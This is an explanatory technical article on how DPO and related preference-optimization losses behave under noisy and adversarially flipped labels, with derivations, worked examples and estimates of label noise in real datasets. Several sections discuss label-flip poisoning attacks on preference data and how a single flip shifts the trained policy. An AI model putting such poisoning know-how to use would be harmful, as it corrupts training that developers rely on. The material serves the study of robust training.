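# How preference optimization responds to mislabeled and adversarially flipped comparisons

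## What does preference optimization do with a labeled comparison?

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. Each training example, called a comparison or pair, consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking which answer is better. Training shifts the model, called the policy, toward the answer labeled better. Developers use the method for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can demonstrate, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation.

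*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most used method, known as DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models that used DPO, alone or with another method. He thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because most labs have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results. Any preference dataset contains some labels that name the wrong answer. How much a wrong label, or flip, changes the model depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

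### Where comparisons come from

The older datasets rest on human choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at each turn. The workers picked the more helpful and honest answer and marked how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as yes-or-no labels of equal weight, however strong the preference.

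*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI saved labor by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yielded every possible pair, so four answers gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Errors in such data come in clusters, so a labeler who puts the best of nine answers last reverses eight pairs.

Much recent data involves no human judge. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the Japanese project LLM-jp sampled four answers per prompt from its own model and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. For most prompts, the score rated helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. The project kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and at least two points higher than the worst. It ended with about 155,000 pairs for the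 smaller of its two models.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for the open model Olmo 3 include 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, and 125,000 pairs in which a strong model's answer is automatically preferred to a weak model's. Nobody reads the answers in this last group, so the label is wrong whenever the weak model does better. The developers chose a wide gap between the models deliberately. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that they first tried answers from uniformly better models and saw no improvement, probably because the preferred and rejected answers had become too similar. In some domains, a program can check the answers instead. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of a correct mathematical solution paired with an incorrect one, and of an instruction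 such as "respond in all lowercase", which a few lines of code can verify.

### From choices to rewards

Nearly all of these methods share one statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, its reward r, and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

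Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time, and one whose reward is 4 higher wins 98%.

The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies this model in two stages. First, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The reward model's loss on a comparison is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when it scores the labeled winner well above the loser. Second, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write answers that earn a high reward, minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy can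 start producing text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or narrow its output to a few high-scoring answers.

DPO merges the two stages, and the derivation takes three steps. For any reward function, mathematicians know the exact policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y an answer and π_ref the reference policy. In words: take the reference's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. The second step solves the same equation for the reward:

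r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the probability that one answer beats the other depends only on the policy and the reference. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy directly to make the observed labels probable.

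### The margin and the gradient weight

Write w for the labeled winner and l for the labeled loser. The margin of a pair is

z = β · ( log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)] ),

and the DPO loss on that pair is −log σ(z). A positive margin means that training has so far moved the policy toward the labeled winner more than toward the loser. A pair with a negative margin is a misranked pair: the model disagrees with the label as recorded, whether or not the label is right.

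The margin measures change from the reference, so it doesn't show which answer is more probable under the policy. Suppose the reference gives the loser a hundred times the winner's probability, and the trained policy gives it only ten times. The margin is positive, but the policy would still write the loser more often. This is common in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO rarely changes which of two answers is more probable.

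Training changes the policy along the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows how hard each pair pushes. The derivative of σ is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Hence the derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The reference is frozen and contributes nothing, and the chain rule gives

gradient = −σ(−z) · β · [ ∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x) ].

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the labeled winner, lowers that of the labeled loser, and scales both changes by σ(−z), the gradient weight.

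At z = −2, the model's ranking contradicts the label and the weight is 0.88, so the pair pushes at almost its full possible strength. The weight is 0.50 at z = 0, where the model favors neither response, and 0.12 at z = 2, where its ranking already matches the label. This weight, σ(−z), is also the probability that the policy assigns to the reverse label under the Bradley-Terry model. It rises as the contradiction grows but never exceeds 1.

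Rafailov and colleagues intended this behavior, and found that a naive version of the method without the weight can make the language model degenerate. They assume that the label is correct when the model disagrees with it, so the same weighting may amplify wrong labels.

Reward models in the two-stage pipeline use the same logistic loss, so they have the same weight, with the difference in rewards in place of z.

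### One prompt, two labels

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is about eleven minutes, followed by cold water, and answer B is three minutes. A careful labeler picks A, because three minutes would leave the yolk liquid.

When training begins, the policy is an exact copy of the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50. A correct label and a flipped one therefore push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, and the weights start to differ only as the policy learns.

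Suppose the policy has since trained on many other cooking questions. The log-probability of A has risen from −20 under the reference to −12, and that of B has fallen from −18 to −30. The changes are +8 and −12, a difference of 20, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 2 if the label names A. The pair then changes the policy little, because the policy has already learned to favor A. If the labeler chose B by mistake, the margin is −2, and the gradient toward the three-minute egg is more than seven times as large as the gradient toward A would have been with the correct label.

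The policy may instead have come to favor the curt answer B by the same amount, perhaps because most winners in the data were short. In that case, the policy misranks the pair when the label is correct.

| The policy has moved toward | The label names | Margin z | Gradient weight | The update favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | A (correct) | 2 | 0.12 | A |
| A (right) | B (flipped) | −2 | 0.88 | B |
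| B (wrong) | A (correct) | −2 | 0.88 | A |
| B (wrong) | B (flipped) | 2 | 0.12 | B |

The two middle rows have the same margin, so the loss gives them the same weight whether the label is a valuable correction or a harmful mistake.

These figures depend on β. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical value of 0.1, while *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gives 0.5. At 0.5, the same change of 20 in log-probability would produce a margin of 10, with a weight near zero for the correct label and near one for the flipped label. But a larger β also holds the policy closer to the reference, so changes of that size become less likely.

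### Kinds of wrong label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, write that DPO treats every reported comparison as correct. The loss has no term for mistaken labels, but the Bradley-Terry model behind it does allow the lower-reward answer to win sometimes, mainly when the two rewards are close. If A's reward is 4 higher than B's, B should win about 2% of the time. If the labeler also presses the wrong button on one comparison in five, B wins about 21% of the time, and the model can fit that rate only with a reward gap much smaller than the true one.

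The simplest case is symmetric noise, in which every label flips with the same probability ε, the flip rate, regardless of what the pair contains. An annotator who presses the wrong button at random produces this kind of noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adopts this model and requires ε to be below one half. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a flip varies with the pair. Labelers may make more mistakes on hard questions, or favor the longer answer regardless of content. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models one version, in which the better answer wins with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true difference in reward and ω is the level of uncertainty. Labels are therefore flipped more often when the two answers are close in reward,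 and as ω grows, the probability of a flip approaches 1/2 for every pair.

In a label-flip attack, an adversary reverses up to K labels in an existing dataset without changing the prompts or answers. The adversary picks the labels whose reversal does the most damage, so K adversarial flips can do more harm than K random ones.

Some labels fit none of these descriptions because neither answer is better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats these ties separately from flips, because reversing a tie's label would replace one arbitrary preference with another.

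### Two measures of the result

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of comparisons, kept out of training, on which the model ranks the two responses as the label does. For DPO this usually means a positive margin; Im and Li count a margin of zero or less as an error. The measure takes little compute and needs no new text from the model, but it is only as reliable as the test labels. If a model matches the true preference on 90% of comparisons and a fifth of the test labels are randomly flipped, its measured accuracy is 74%. Im and Li avoid this problem in their analysis by flipping only training labels and defining error against clean pairs.

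Accuracy also measures how well a model ranks answers that somebody else wrote. Lambert points out that the DPO loss can fall while the probability of the winning answer falls too, provided the losing answer's probability falls faster. The model then gets better at ranking pairs without becoming more likely to write the good answer. In his lecture on preference data, he similarly criticizes the accuracy of reward models as "a proxy for a proxy".

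Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to that of a named comparison model or, sometimes, to a reference text. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries were preferred about 61% of the time, and those from the older reinforcement learning pipeline about 57%.

The choice of judge can change such figures by more than that difference. In a separate test, the same researchers compared DPO summaries directly with those of the older pipeline. Human raters preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. GPT-4 preferred them in 47% when asked only which summary was better, and in 54% when also asked which was more concise. The gap arose because GPT-4 favored long, repetitive text under the simpler prompt. On individual summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one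 another (67 to 70%, against 65%).

A win rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Cho and colleagues report win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, so 50% means no gain over DPO, while Rafailov and colleagues' 61% is a win rate against human writing.

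## Does the extra weight on misranked pairs amplify wrong labels?

In the egg example, a flipped label pushed the policy more than seven times as hard as the correct label would have. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting aggressive and warn that it "may amplify the impact of noise". *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes the same boost to mismatched pairs as improving learning. Either description can fit a given pair, because the weight depends only on the margin. Over a whole dataset, though, correct and flipped labels push the policy in opposite directions, and a short calculation shows which have the larger total effect.

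### The flips' share of the gradient

Take a group of pairs that the policy treats alike, such as many rewordings of the egg question. Suppose the policy has learned their true ranking with margin z, and that a fraction ε of the labels are flips. A correctly labeled pair then has gradient weight σ(−z). In a flipped pair the winner and loser have changed places, so the recorded margin is −z and the weight is σ(z). These two weights always sum to 1. The flips' share of the group's total weight is

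share = εσ(z) / [εσ(z) + (1 − ε)σ(−z)].

Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, each extra unit of margin multiplies the ratio of flipped to correct weight by about 2.7. With 10% flips, the numbers are:

| Margin z for the true ranking | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Flips' share of total weight | Correct push minus flipped push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% | 0.17 |
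| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% | 0.02 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% | −0.05 |

At the start of training, the 10% of labels that are flipped carry 10% of the weight. Their share more than doubles by margin 1 and reaches half just above margin 2. In this sense, Liang and colleagues are right about amplification. But the share rises mainly because correct labels lose weight. Between margins 0 and 3, the weight of a correct label shrinks by a factor of more than ten, while the weight of a flipped label grows by a factor of 1.9. A flipped label's weight can at most double, since it starts at 0.50 and approaches 1.

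### Where the pushes cancel

The last column of the table is (1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z). Because the two weights sum to 1, this simplifies to σ(−z) − ε. Without flips, the push would be σ(−z), which is positive at every margin, so the margin would go on growing. Flips subtract a constant ε from it. The push falls to zero when σ(−z) = ε, which happens at

z = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

This is the balance margin, where the flips' share reaches 50%. It equals 2.2 for 10% flips, 1.4 for 20% and 0.4 for 40%. Beyond it, the net push is negative and brings the margin back. The balance margin is positive for any flip rate below one half, so with unlimited data and symmetric noise, flips limit how strongly the policy favors the better answer but do not change which answer it favors.

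The calculation assumes that the better answer would always win if nobody made a mistake. Liang and colleagues prove a version without that assumption. If careful labelers would choose answer A with probability P, the DPO optimum under symmetric flips assigns A the probability

P + (1 − 2P)ε.

Suppose careful labelers would pick A 90% of the time and one label in five is flipped. The optimal probability is then 74%, and the margin falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. A flip rate ε below one half multiplies the distance between the probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, so the probability stays on the same side of one half. Liang and colleagues conclude from this theorem that DPO is not noise-tolerant. That is fair if the goal is to recover the right probability, but the flips don't change which response ranks higher.

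A smaller margin can still affect what the model writes. At the balance margin, training has multiplied the odds of the better answer over the worse one by ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) relative to the reference. With β = 0.5 and 10% flips, the factor is 81, so if the reference favors the worse answer by a hundred to one, the trained model still favors it. With 30% flips the factor is only 5.4. At β = 0.1 the limit rarely matters, since the factor is more than three billion even with 10% flips.

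### What a single flip changes

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a result about flipping a single label that seems to contradict amplification. The result applies to log-linear policies, a simplified class in which every answer y to a prompt x has a fixed list of numerical features ψ(x, y), and the answer's probability is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)). Training changes only the weights θ. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that, in a language model, the last layer supplies θ and the rest of the network supplies the features.

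For such a policy, the difference ∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x) in the DPO gradient is just the feature difference Δψ = ψ(x, w) − ψ(x, l). Let w be the truly better answer, l the worse one and z the margin for the true ranking. Then:

- with the correct label, the pair's gradient is −βσ(−z)Δψ;
- with the flipped label, it is +βσ(z)Δψ;
- the difference is β[σ(z) + σ(−z)]Δψ = βΔψ.

Flipping a label shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector throughout training, regardless of the margin, because the flip both removes a correct push and adds a wrong one. At margin 0, each makes up half of the shift. At margin 2, the missing correct push makes up 12% and the wrong push 88%.

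Whether the weighting amplifies a flipped label therefore depends on the baseline. A flip adds the same error to the gradient at every margin when the baseline is the same pair labeled correctly. If the baseline is a dataset without the pair, the error is βσ(z)Δψ, which grows with the margin but never exceeds twice its initial size.

The weighting does control how strongly the correct pairs counteract a flipped label. A flip moves the policy until the gradients from the remaining pairs offset it. The distance depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as θ moves. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the curvature for each pair. It is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at margin 0, about 0.10 at margin 2 and 0.018 at margin 4. To a first approximation, the same flip moves a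 policy about 14 times as far when the surrounding correct pairs have margin 4 as when they have margin 0. As the policy moves, the margins of those pairs shrink and their weights rise, so the displacement eventually stops.

For neural policies, Yang and colleagues show that the shift becomes β[∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)]. The gradient weight still cancels, but the bracketed term now depends on the current parameters, so the same flip can push them in different directions at different stages of training. The loss is also no longer convex, and the shift at one point doesn't determine where training ends. For log-linear policies, by contrast, an attacker who knows the features can compute every flip's effect before training begins.

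### Small β and short training

Early in training, while margins are still near zero, the weight σ(−z) is about 1/2 − z/4, so all labels count almost equally and each flipped label cancels one correct label. The policy still moves in the right direction, at 80% of its clean-data speed with 10% of labels flipped and at 20% with 40% flipped.

Im and Li prove a guarantee for roughly this regime. In their model, the prompts form two clusters in the network's internal representation, each with its own correct answer, and training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on clean pairs stays near zero for flip rates ε up to slightly below one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 10% to 40% flips requires about 16 times as many. The result covers DPO and two other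 losses, SLiC and IPO, as expected early in training, because all three give every pair nearly the same weight when margins are near zero.

Large margins also take a long time to reach. Suppose a margin grows at a rate proportional to the net push. On clean data, going from 0 to 1 takes 2.7 units of time, from 1 to 2 takes 5.7, and from 2 to 3 takes 13.7. With 10% flips, reaching margin 1 takes 1.4 times as long as on clean data, and reaching margin 2 takes 2.4 times as long. The margin then approaches 2.2 but never reaches it. Stopping early therefore loses little of what the model can learn from the correct labels, and it avoids the long period in which flips account for nearly half the weight.

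A small β has a similar effect. In the egg example, β = 0.1 gave a margin of 2, at which flips at a rate of 10% hold 45% of the total weight. With β = 0.01, the same change in log-probability gives a margin of 0.2, so each correct pair has a weight of 0.45, each flipped pair has 0.55, and the flips hold 12% of the total. However, a small β only delays the imbalance. The balance margin does not depend on β, so the policy can move ten times as far in log-probability as it could with β = 0.1 before reaching that margin, with only a weak constraint keeping it close to the reference.

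Yang and colleagues also point out that a smaller β weakens the effect of each flip, since the shift is βΔψ. But it weakens the effect of every correct label by the same factor, which limits the benefit.

### One label per pair

The balance margin exists because correct labels on the same or similar pairs counteract the flips. But most preference datasets record only one label per pair, so if the policy can fit a flipped pair without affecting any other pair, nothing counteracts that flip.

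*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that with one recorded preference per pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the difference in reward is infinite, and the policy overfits whatever the value of β. The constant β only rescales the margin, and increasing any finite margin would still reduce the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO loses a source of regularization by dropping the separate reward model, and may end up with a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt. For a flipped pair, that answer could be the one wrongly labeled as preferred.

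Researchers have worked out how this outcome arises in ordinary classification, where a model sorts single examples into categories. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on data with 40% of the labels randomly changed. The classifier first learned to predict the true category even for many of the mislabeled images, but later memorized the wrong labels.

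They then proved that the same two phases occur in a much simpler model, a linear classifier separating two overlapping clouds of points, when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples. Early on, all examples have similar weights, and the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of learning. As the classifier improves, the weights of correctly labeled examples shrink and those of mislabeled examples grow. Each point also has random features of its own, and with so many dimensions the classifier can use them to fit every wrong label individually.

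Log-linear DPO is also a linear classifier, with the feature difference Δψ as its input and the same logistic loss. The theorem assumes a particular distribution of points, so it does not automatically apply to DPO, but the changing weights central to it are those in the table above.

Memorizing a flipped label does not always do much harm. Once the policy has fitted the wrong label, the recorded margin is positive and the pair's weight falls toward zero, so the pair has little further effect on training. The lasting harm depends on what the policy changed to fit the label. Learning one bad answer to one oddly worded prompt does little harm, but a policy that fits several flips by favoring short answers also changes its behavior on prompts that nobody labeled.

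### Pairs that share features

Memorization comes from too much flexibility, but too little flexibility causes a different failure that even unlimited data doesn't prevent. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, a family of methods that combine simple classifiers into a weighted vote by minimizing a loss. Their theorem covers the logistic loss and any other loss that is convex and smooth, never rises as the margin grows, slopes downward at a margin of zero, and approaches zero for large margins.

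For any such loss and any rate of symmetric noise between zero and one half, there is a dataset that a linear classifier can label perfectly, with a margin. But the classifier that minimizes the loss on the noisy version of that dataset gets half of the clean examples wrong.

The dataset has only two features and four examples, two of them identical. All four have the true label "positive", and the distances depend on a small number γ. Long and Servedio call the examples the large-margin example, the puller and the two penalizers. With the logistic loss, 10% flips and γ = 0.01, the minimum lies at a weight of about 2.3 on the first feature and 18.8 on the second, which gives these margins:

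| Example | Features | Margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 2.3 |
| Puller | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 |

The first feature alone would classify every example correctly. But the puller and the penalizers have so little of it that giving them comfortable margins would require a weight in the hundreds, and the flipped copies of the large-margin example would then have a very large loss. So the first weight stops near 2.2, the large-margin example's balance margin, and the other three examples have margins of about 0.02. Adding weight to the second feature reduces the loss, because each unit adds 0.05 to the puller's margin and takes only 0.01 from each penalizer's. That weight therefore rises until both penalizers are misclassified.

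This trap depends on the flips, because a correctly labeled example imposes no penalty on a large margin. The extra weight on contradictions contributes to it. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) found, in an experiment with a 21-feature version of the problem, that mislabeled large-margin examples and pullers had weights close to one, while each penalizer had a small weight.

Long and Servedio also prove that for each safeguard based on stopping early or limiting the total size of the weights, there is a dataset on which these methods still fail. Short training is therefore only partly reassuring, since Im and Li's guarantee relies on well-separated clusters, which the four-example dataset lacks.

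Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the usual summary, that noise defeats convex losses, leaves out the role of the linear model. Their boosting algorithm minimizes the same kinds of convex loss but can build richer classifiers, including decision trees and nearest-neighbor rules. On Long and Servedio's data, it finds the best possible predictor at any noise level below one half. Long and Servedio had already explained why. A model free to choose any margin for each example can give all of them the same low confidence, so every flip adds the same loss. In the terms used here, each example settles at its own balance margin.

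Mansour and colleagues make a strong case, but their setting assumes that training covers every possible input, which rules out the overfitting that can occur with preference data. A richer model avoids the failure caused by shared features but can more easily memorize individual flipped labels. Large language models have enough parameters to memorize a great deal, yet they also learn broad tendencies, such as a preferred length or tone, that affect many answers at once, so both failures are possible in principle. Long and Servedio's theorem proves that bad datasets exist but does not show how common they are among real preference data.

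### Flips that follow a pattern

The balance margin depends on the flip rate for each kind of pair, which can differ greatly from the dataset average. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 10% of pairs, labelers choose the longer one in 70% of these, and they make no other mistakes. Then only 7% of all labels are wrong, but the balance margin for that 10% of pairs is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. A policy that can recognize these pairs learns to rank them backwards, and more data of the same kind makes this outcome more certain.

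Once the policy has learned to prefer longer responses, the flipped labels agree with it and get low weight, while pairs with correct labels count as misranked and get extra weight. This extra weight is the main force slowing the policy's drift toward longer responses, but it can't reverse the drift when the flip rate is above one half.

Flip rates that vary from pair to pair do not harm the ranking as long as none exceeds one half. Im and Li's model of uncertain labelers meets this condition, because the better answer is always more likely to win.

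Im and Li also suggest that if every pair has its own flip rate, their guarantee should hold with the average rate in place of ε. This is plausible when the rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs, but fails otherwise. In their two-cluster setting, for example, flipping 80% of one cluster and none of the other gives an average rate of 40%, which is below one half, but most labels in the first cluster are wrong. They do expect a higher error when an adversary chooses the worst possible arrangement of flips.

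### Other weight curves

DPO's weight is one choice among several. SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which pushes with constant force until the margin reaches 1 and then stops. IPO, or identity policy optimization, uses the squared loss (z − 1/2)². It aims for a margin of exactly 1/2, so beyond that point its weight is negative and pulls the margin back down. The losses differ in overall scale, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable:

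| Recorded margin | DPO: σ(−z) | SLiC | IPO: 1 − 2z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1 | 9 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −3 |

As the model disagrees more strongly with a label, DPO's weight on the pair levels off at 1 and IPO's grows without limit, while SLiC's is constant for every misranked pair. Unlike redescending losses, none of the three reduces the weight when the disagreement is strong.

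With SLiC, correct and flipped labels have equal weight until the policy reaches margin 1, so the flips' share of the weight stays at ε. Above margin 1, only the flipped labels have weight, and they push the margin back to 1. The balance margin is therefore 1 at any flip rate below one half. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the hinge loss, whose slope changes abruptly, but on their example with 10% flips and γ = 0.01, the minimum of the hinge loss also misclassifies both penalizers.

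IPO is harder to judge because it limits how far a single label can eventually move the policy, but does not limit the label's weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends IPO for data with an unknown flip rate, on the grounds that mislabeled pairs have "bounded influence". The weight curve contradicts this, since a flipped pair that the policy ranks correctly with margin 4 has nine times its initial weight. In practice, margins that large should be rare under IPO, because correct labels stop the margin at 1/2. With 10% flips, the balance margin is 0.4, where a flipped label has a weight of only 1.8. If the policy memorizes a flipped label, the margin settles at 1/2 in the wrong direction, whereas under DPO it would keep growing.

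For log-linear policies, the squared loss has another advantage. Minimizing it amounts to linear regression, for which *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* gives the exact solution:

θ = (1/2β) (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ**1**.

Each row of X is one pair's feature difference, and **1** is a column of ones. A flip reverses the sign of a row, which leaves XᵀX unchanged. Random flips at rate ε multiply Xᵀ**1** by 1 − 2ε on average. Symmetric noise therefore shrinks the average solution without changing any ranking, despite the unbounded weight. Even when every label is correct, though, the squared loss misclassifies the penalizers in Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 0.01.

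The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, removes the weighting entirely and pushes every pair with the same force at every margin. Flips then keep a share of exactly ε of the total force throughout training, and if the size of the model's weights is capped, symmetric noise does not change which linear model minimizes the loss. But this loss can fail even on clean data. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a clean dataset of three points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. One point carries half of the total probability, and minimizing the unhinged loss misclassifies it, for an error rate of 50%. The loss falls as much when a positive margin grows as when a misranked example's margin improves by the same amount, so the two easy points outweigh the hard one.

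## How common are wrong labels, and how much do they harm the trained model?

The balance margin depends on the flip rate ε, which the calculations so far have taken as known. Nobody knows ε for real datasets. Papers often put it at 20–40%, but most of the numbers behind that range do not measure human mistakes.

### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

The range comes from a table that Gao, Alon and Metzler compiled from six earlier works in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). Liang and colleagues cite seven works for the same range, but these are that paper and the same six, so the apparent broad agreement in the literature comes from one table.

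Only one of its rows covers human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, 19–37% of crowdworkers' choices differed from the reference. The other rows cover machine labelers, with noise rates from 15% to about 41% for language models acting as judges and from 21% to 37% for reward models. A machine's choice counts as noise when it differs from a reference label, which usually came from a person. A reward model that matches the human choice on 65% of pairs is therefore counted as 35% noisy.

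That reading is fair only if the reference is right. Suppose people mislabel 15% of pairs and a reward model independently gets 25% wrong. The two then disagree on 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.25, or 32.5% of pairs, which matches neither error rate. The measured rate can also depend heavily on who provides the reference labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had trained experts, a second group of annotators and a GPT-4 pipeline all judge pairs of answers as better, the same or worse. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% of pairs and with the other group on 44%, so its noise rate could be 36% or 56%, depending on the reference.

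### The estimate for HH-RLHF

Im and Li put the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworker comparisons, at 25–30%, citing *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Wang, Zheng and colleagues inferred their figure from reward models, without having people relabel the pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each in a different random order. For every training pair, they averaged how much higher the ten models scored the labeled winner than the labeled loser. For about 25% of pairs, the average was negative: the models scored the labeled loser higher overall, even though they had trained on those labels.

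Two further tests suggest that many of these labels are wrong. The researchers sorted held-out pairs by the same average and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. They also split the training data into ten equal parts by this average and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels in those parts improved them. The models trained on the next two parts performed at roughly chance. On this evidence, Wang and colleagues sort the data into incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs, which would make about 20% of the labels incorrect and another 20% nearly uninformative.

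The count could be too high or too low. A correct label on a hard question looks wrong if all ten models lack the knowledge needed to recognize the better answer, and a flipped label looks right if the models have memorized it. GPT-4 is not an independent check either, since it may share the reward models' biases, such as favoring long answers. The gain from reversing the lowest fifth shows that those labels run against the majority's pattern, but they would also do so if a minority of labelers sincerely wanted something else. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, are more careful than most who cite the result, and write that a negative average indicates "a possible mis-label".

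### How often people disagree

Wang and colleagues cite two measurements of agreement between people, which don't rely on reward models. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73%.

A disagreement rate is not an error rate either, because two labelers are involved. If every pair has a right answer and both labelers err independently at rate ε, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

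2ε(1 − ε).

A disagreement rate of 27% then implies a flip rate of about 16%, and 37% implies about 24%. But if Anthropic's researchers never made a mistake, every disagreement would be a crowdworker error, and the same 37% disagreement rate would imply a flip rate of 37%.

Many disagreements are also about whether a pair is a tie, rather than which response is better. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, the experts and the other annotators gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Without a "same" option, annotators would have had to pick a winner on those pairs, which would have produced many more apparent errors.

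People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of cases. This fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when they had originally called the answer only "slightly better". The sample is small, but the self-agreement rate is about the same as the agreement between different people at Anthropic and OpenAI. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM and PluriHarms, two larger datasets in which people rated answers on a numerical scale. It compares each person's ratings of near-identical items and finds gaps of 15 points or more, which it counts as inconsistent, throughout both datasets.

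### Slips, near-ties and tastes

A label can look wrong for at least three reasons. The labeler may have slipped, by pressing the wrong button or overlooking a factual error. The answers may be so close that the choice was arbitrary. Or the labeler may want something that other people don't. Repeating the question would help to separate these cases:

| Reason | The same person labels the pair again | Other people label the pair |
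|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually picks the other answer | Mostly pick the other answer |
| Near-tie | May pick either | Split about evenly |
| Taste | Picks the same answer | Split according to taste |

*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each of the 10,461 pairs in the MultiPref dataset, and that about 26% of their judgments were ties. If the labelers had been forced to choose and had guessed at random on ties, those guesses alone would have made about 13% of labels differ from any fixed set of reference labels.

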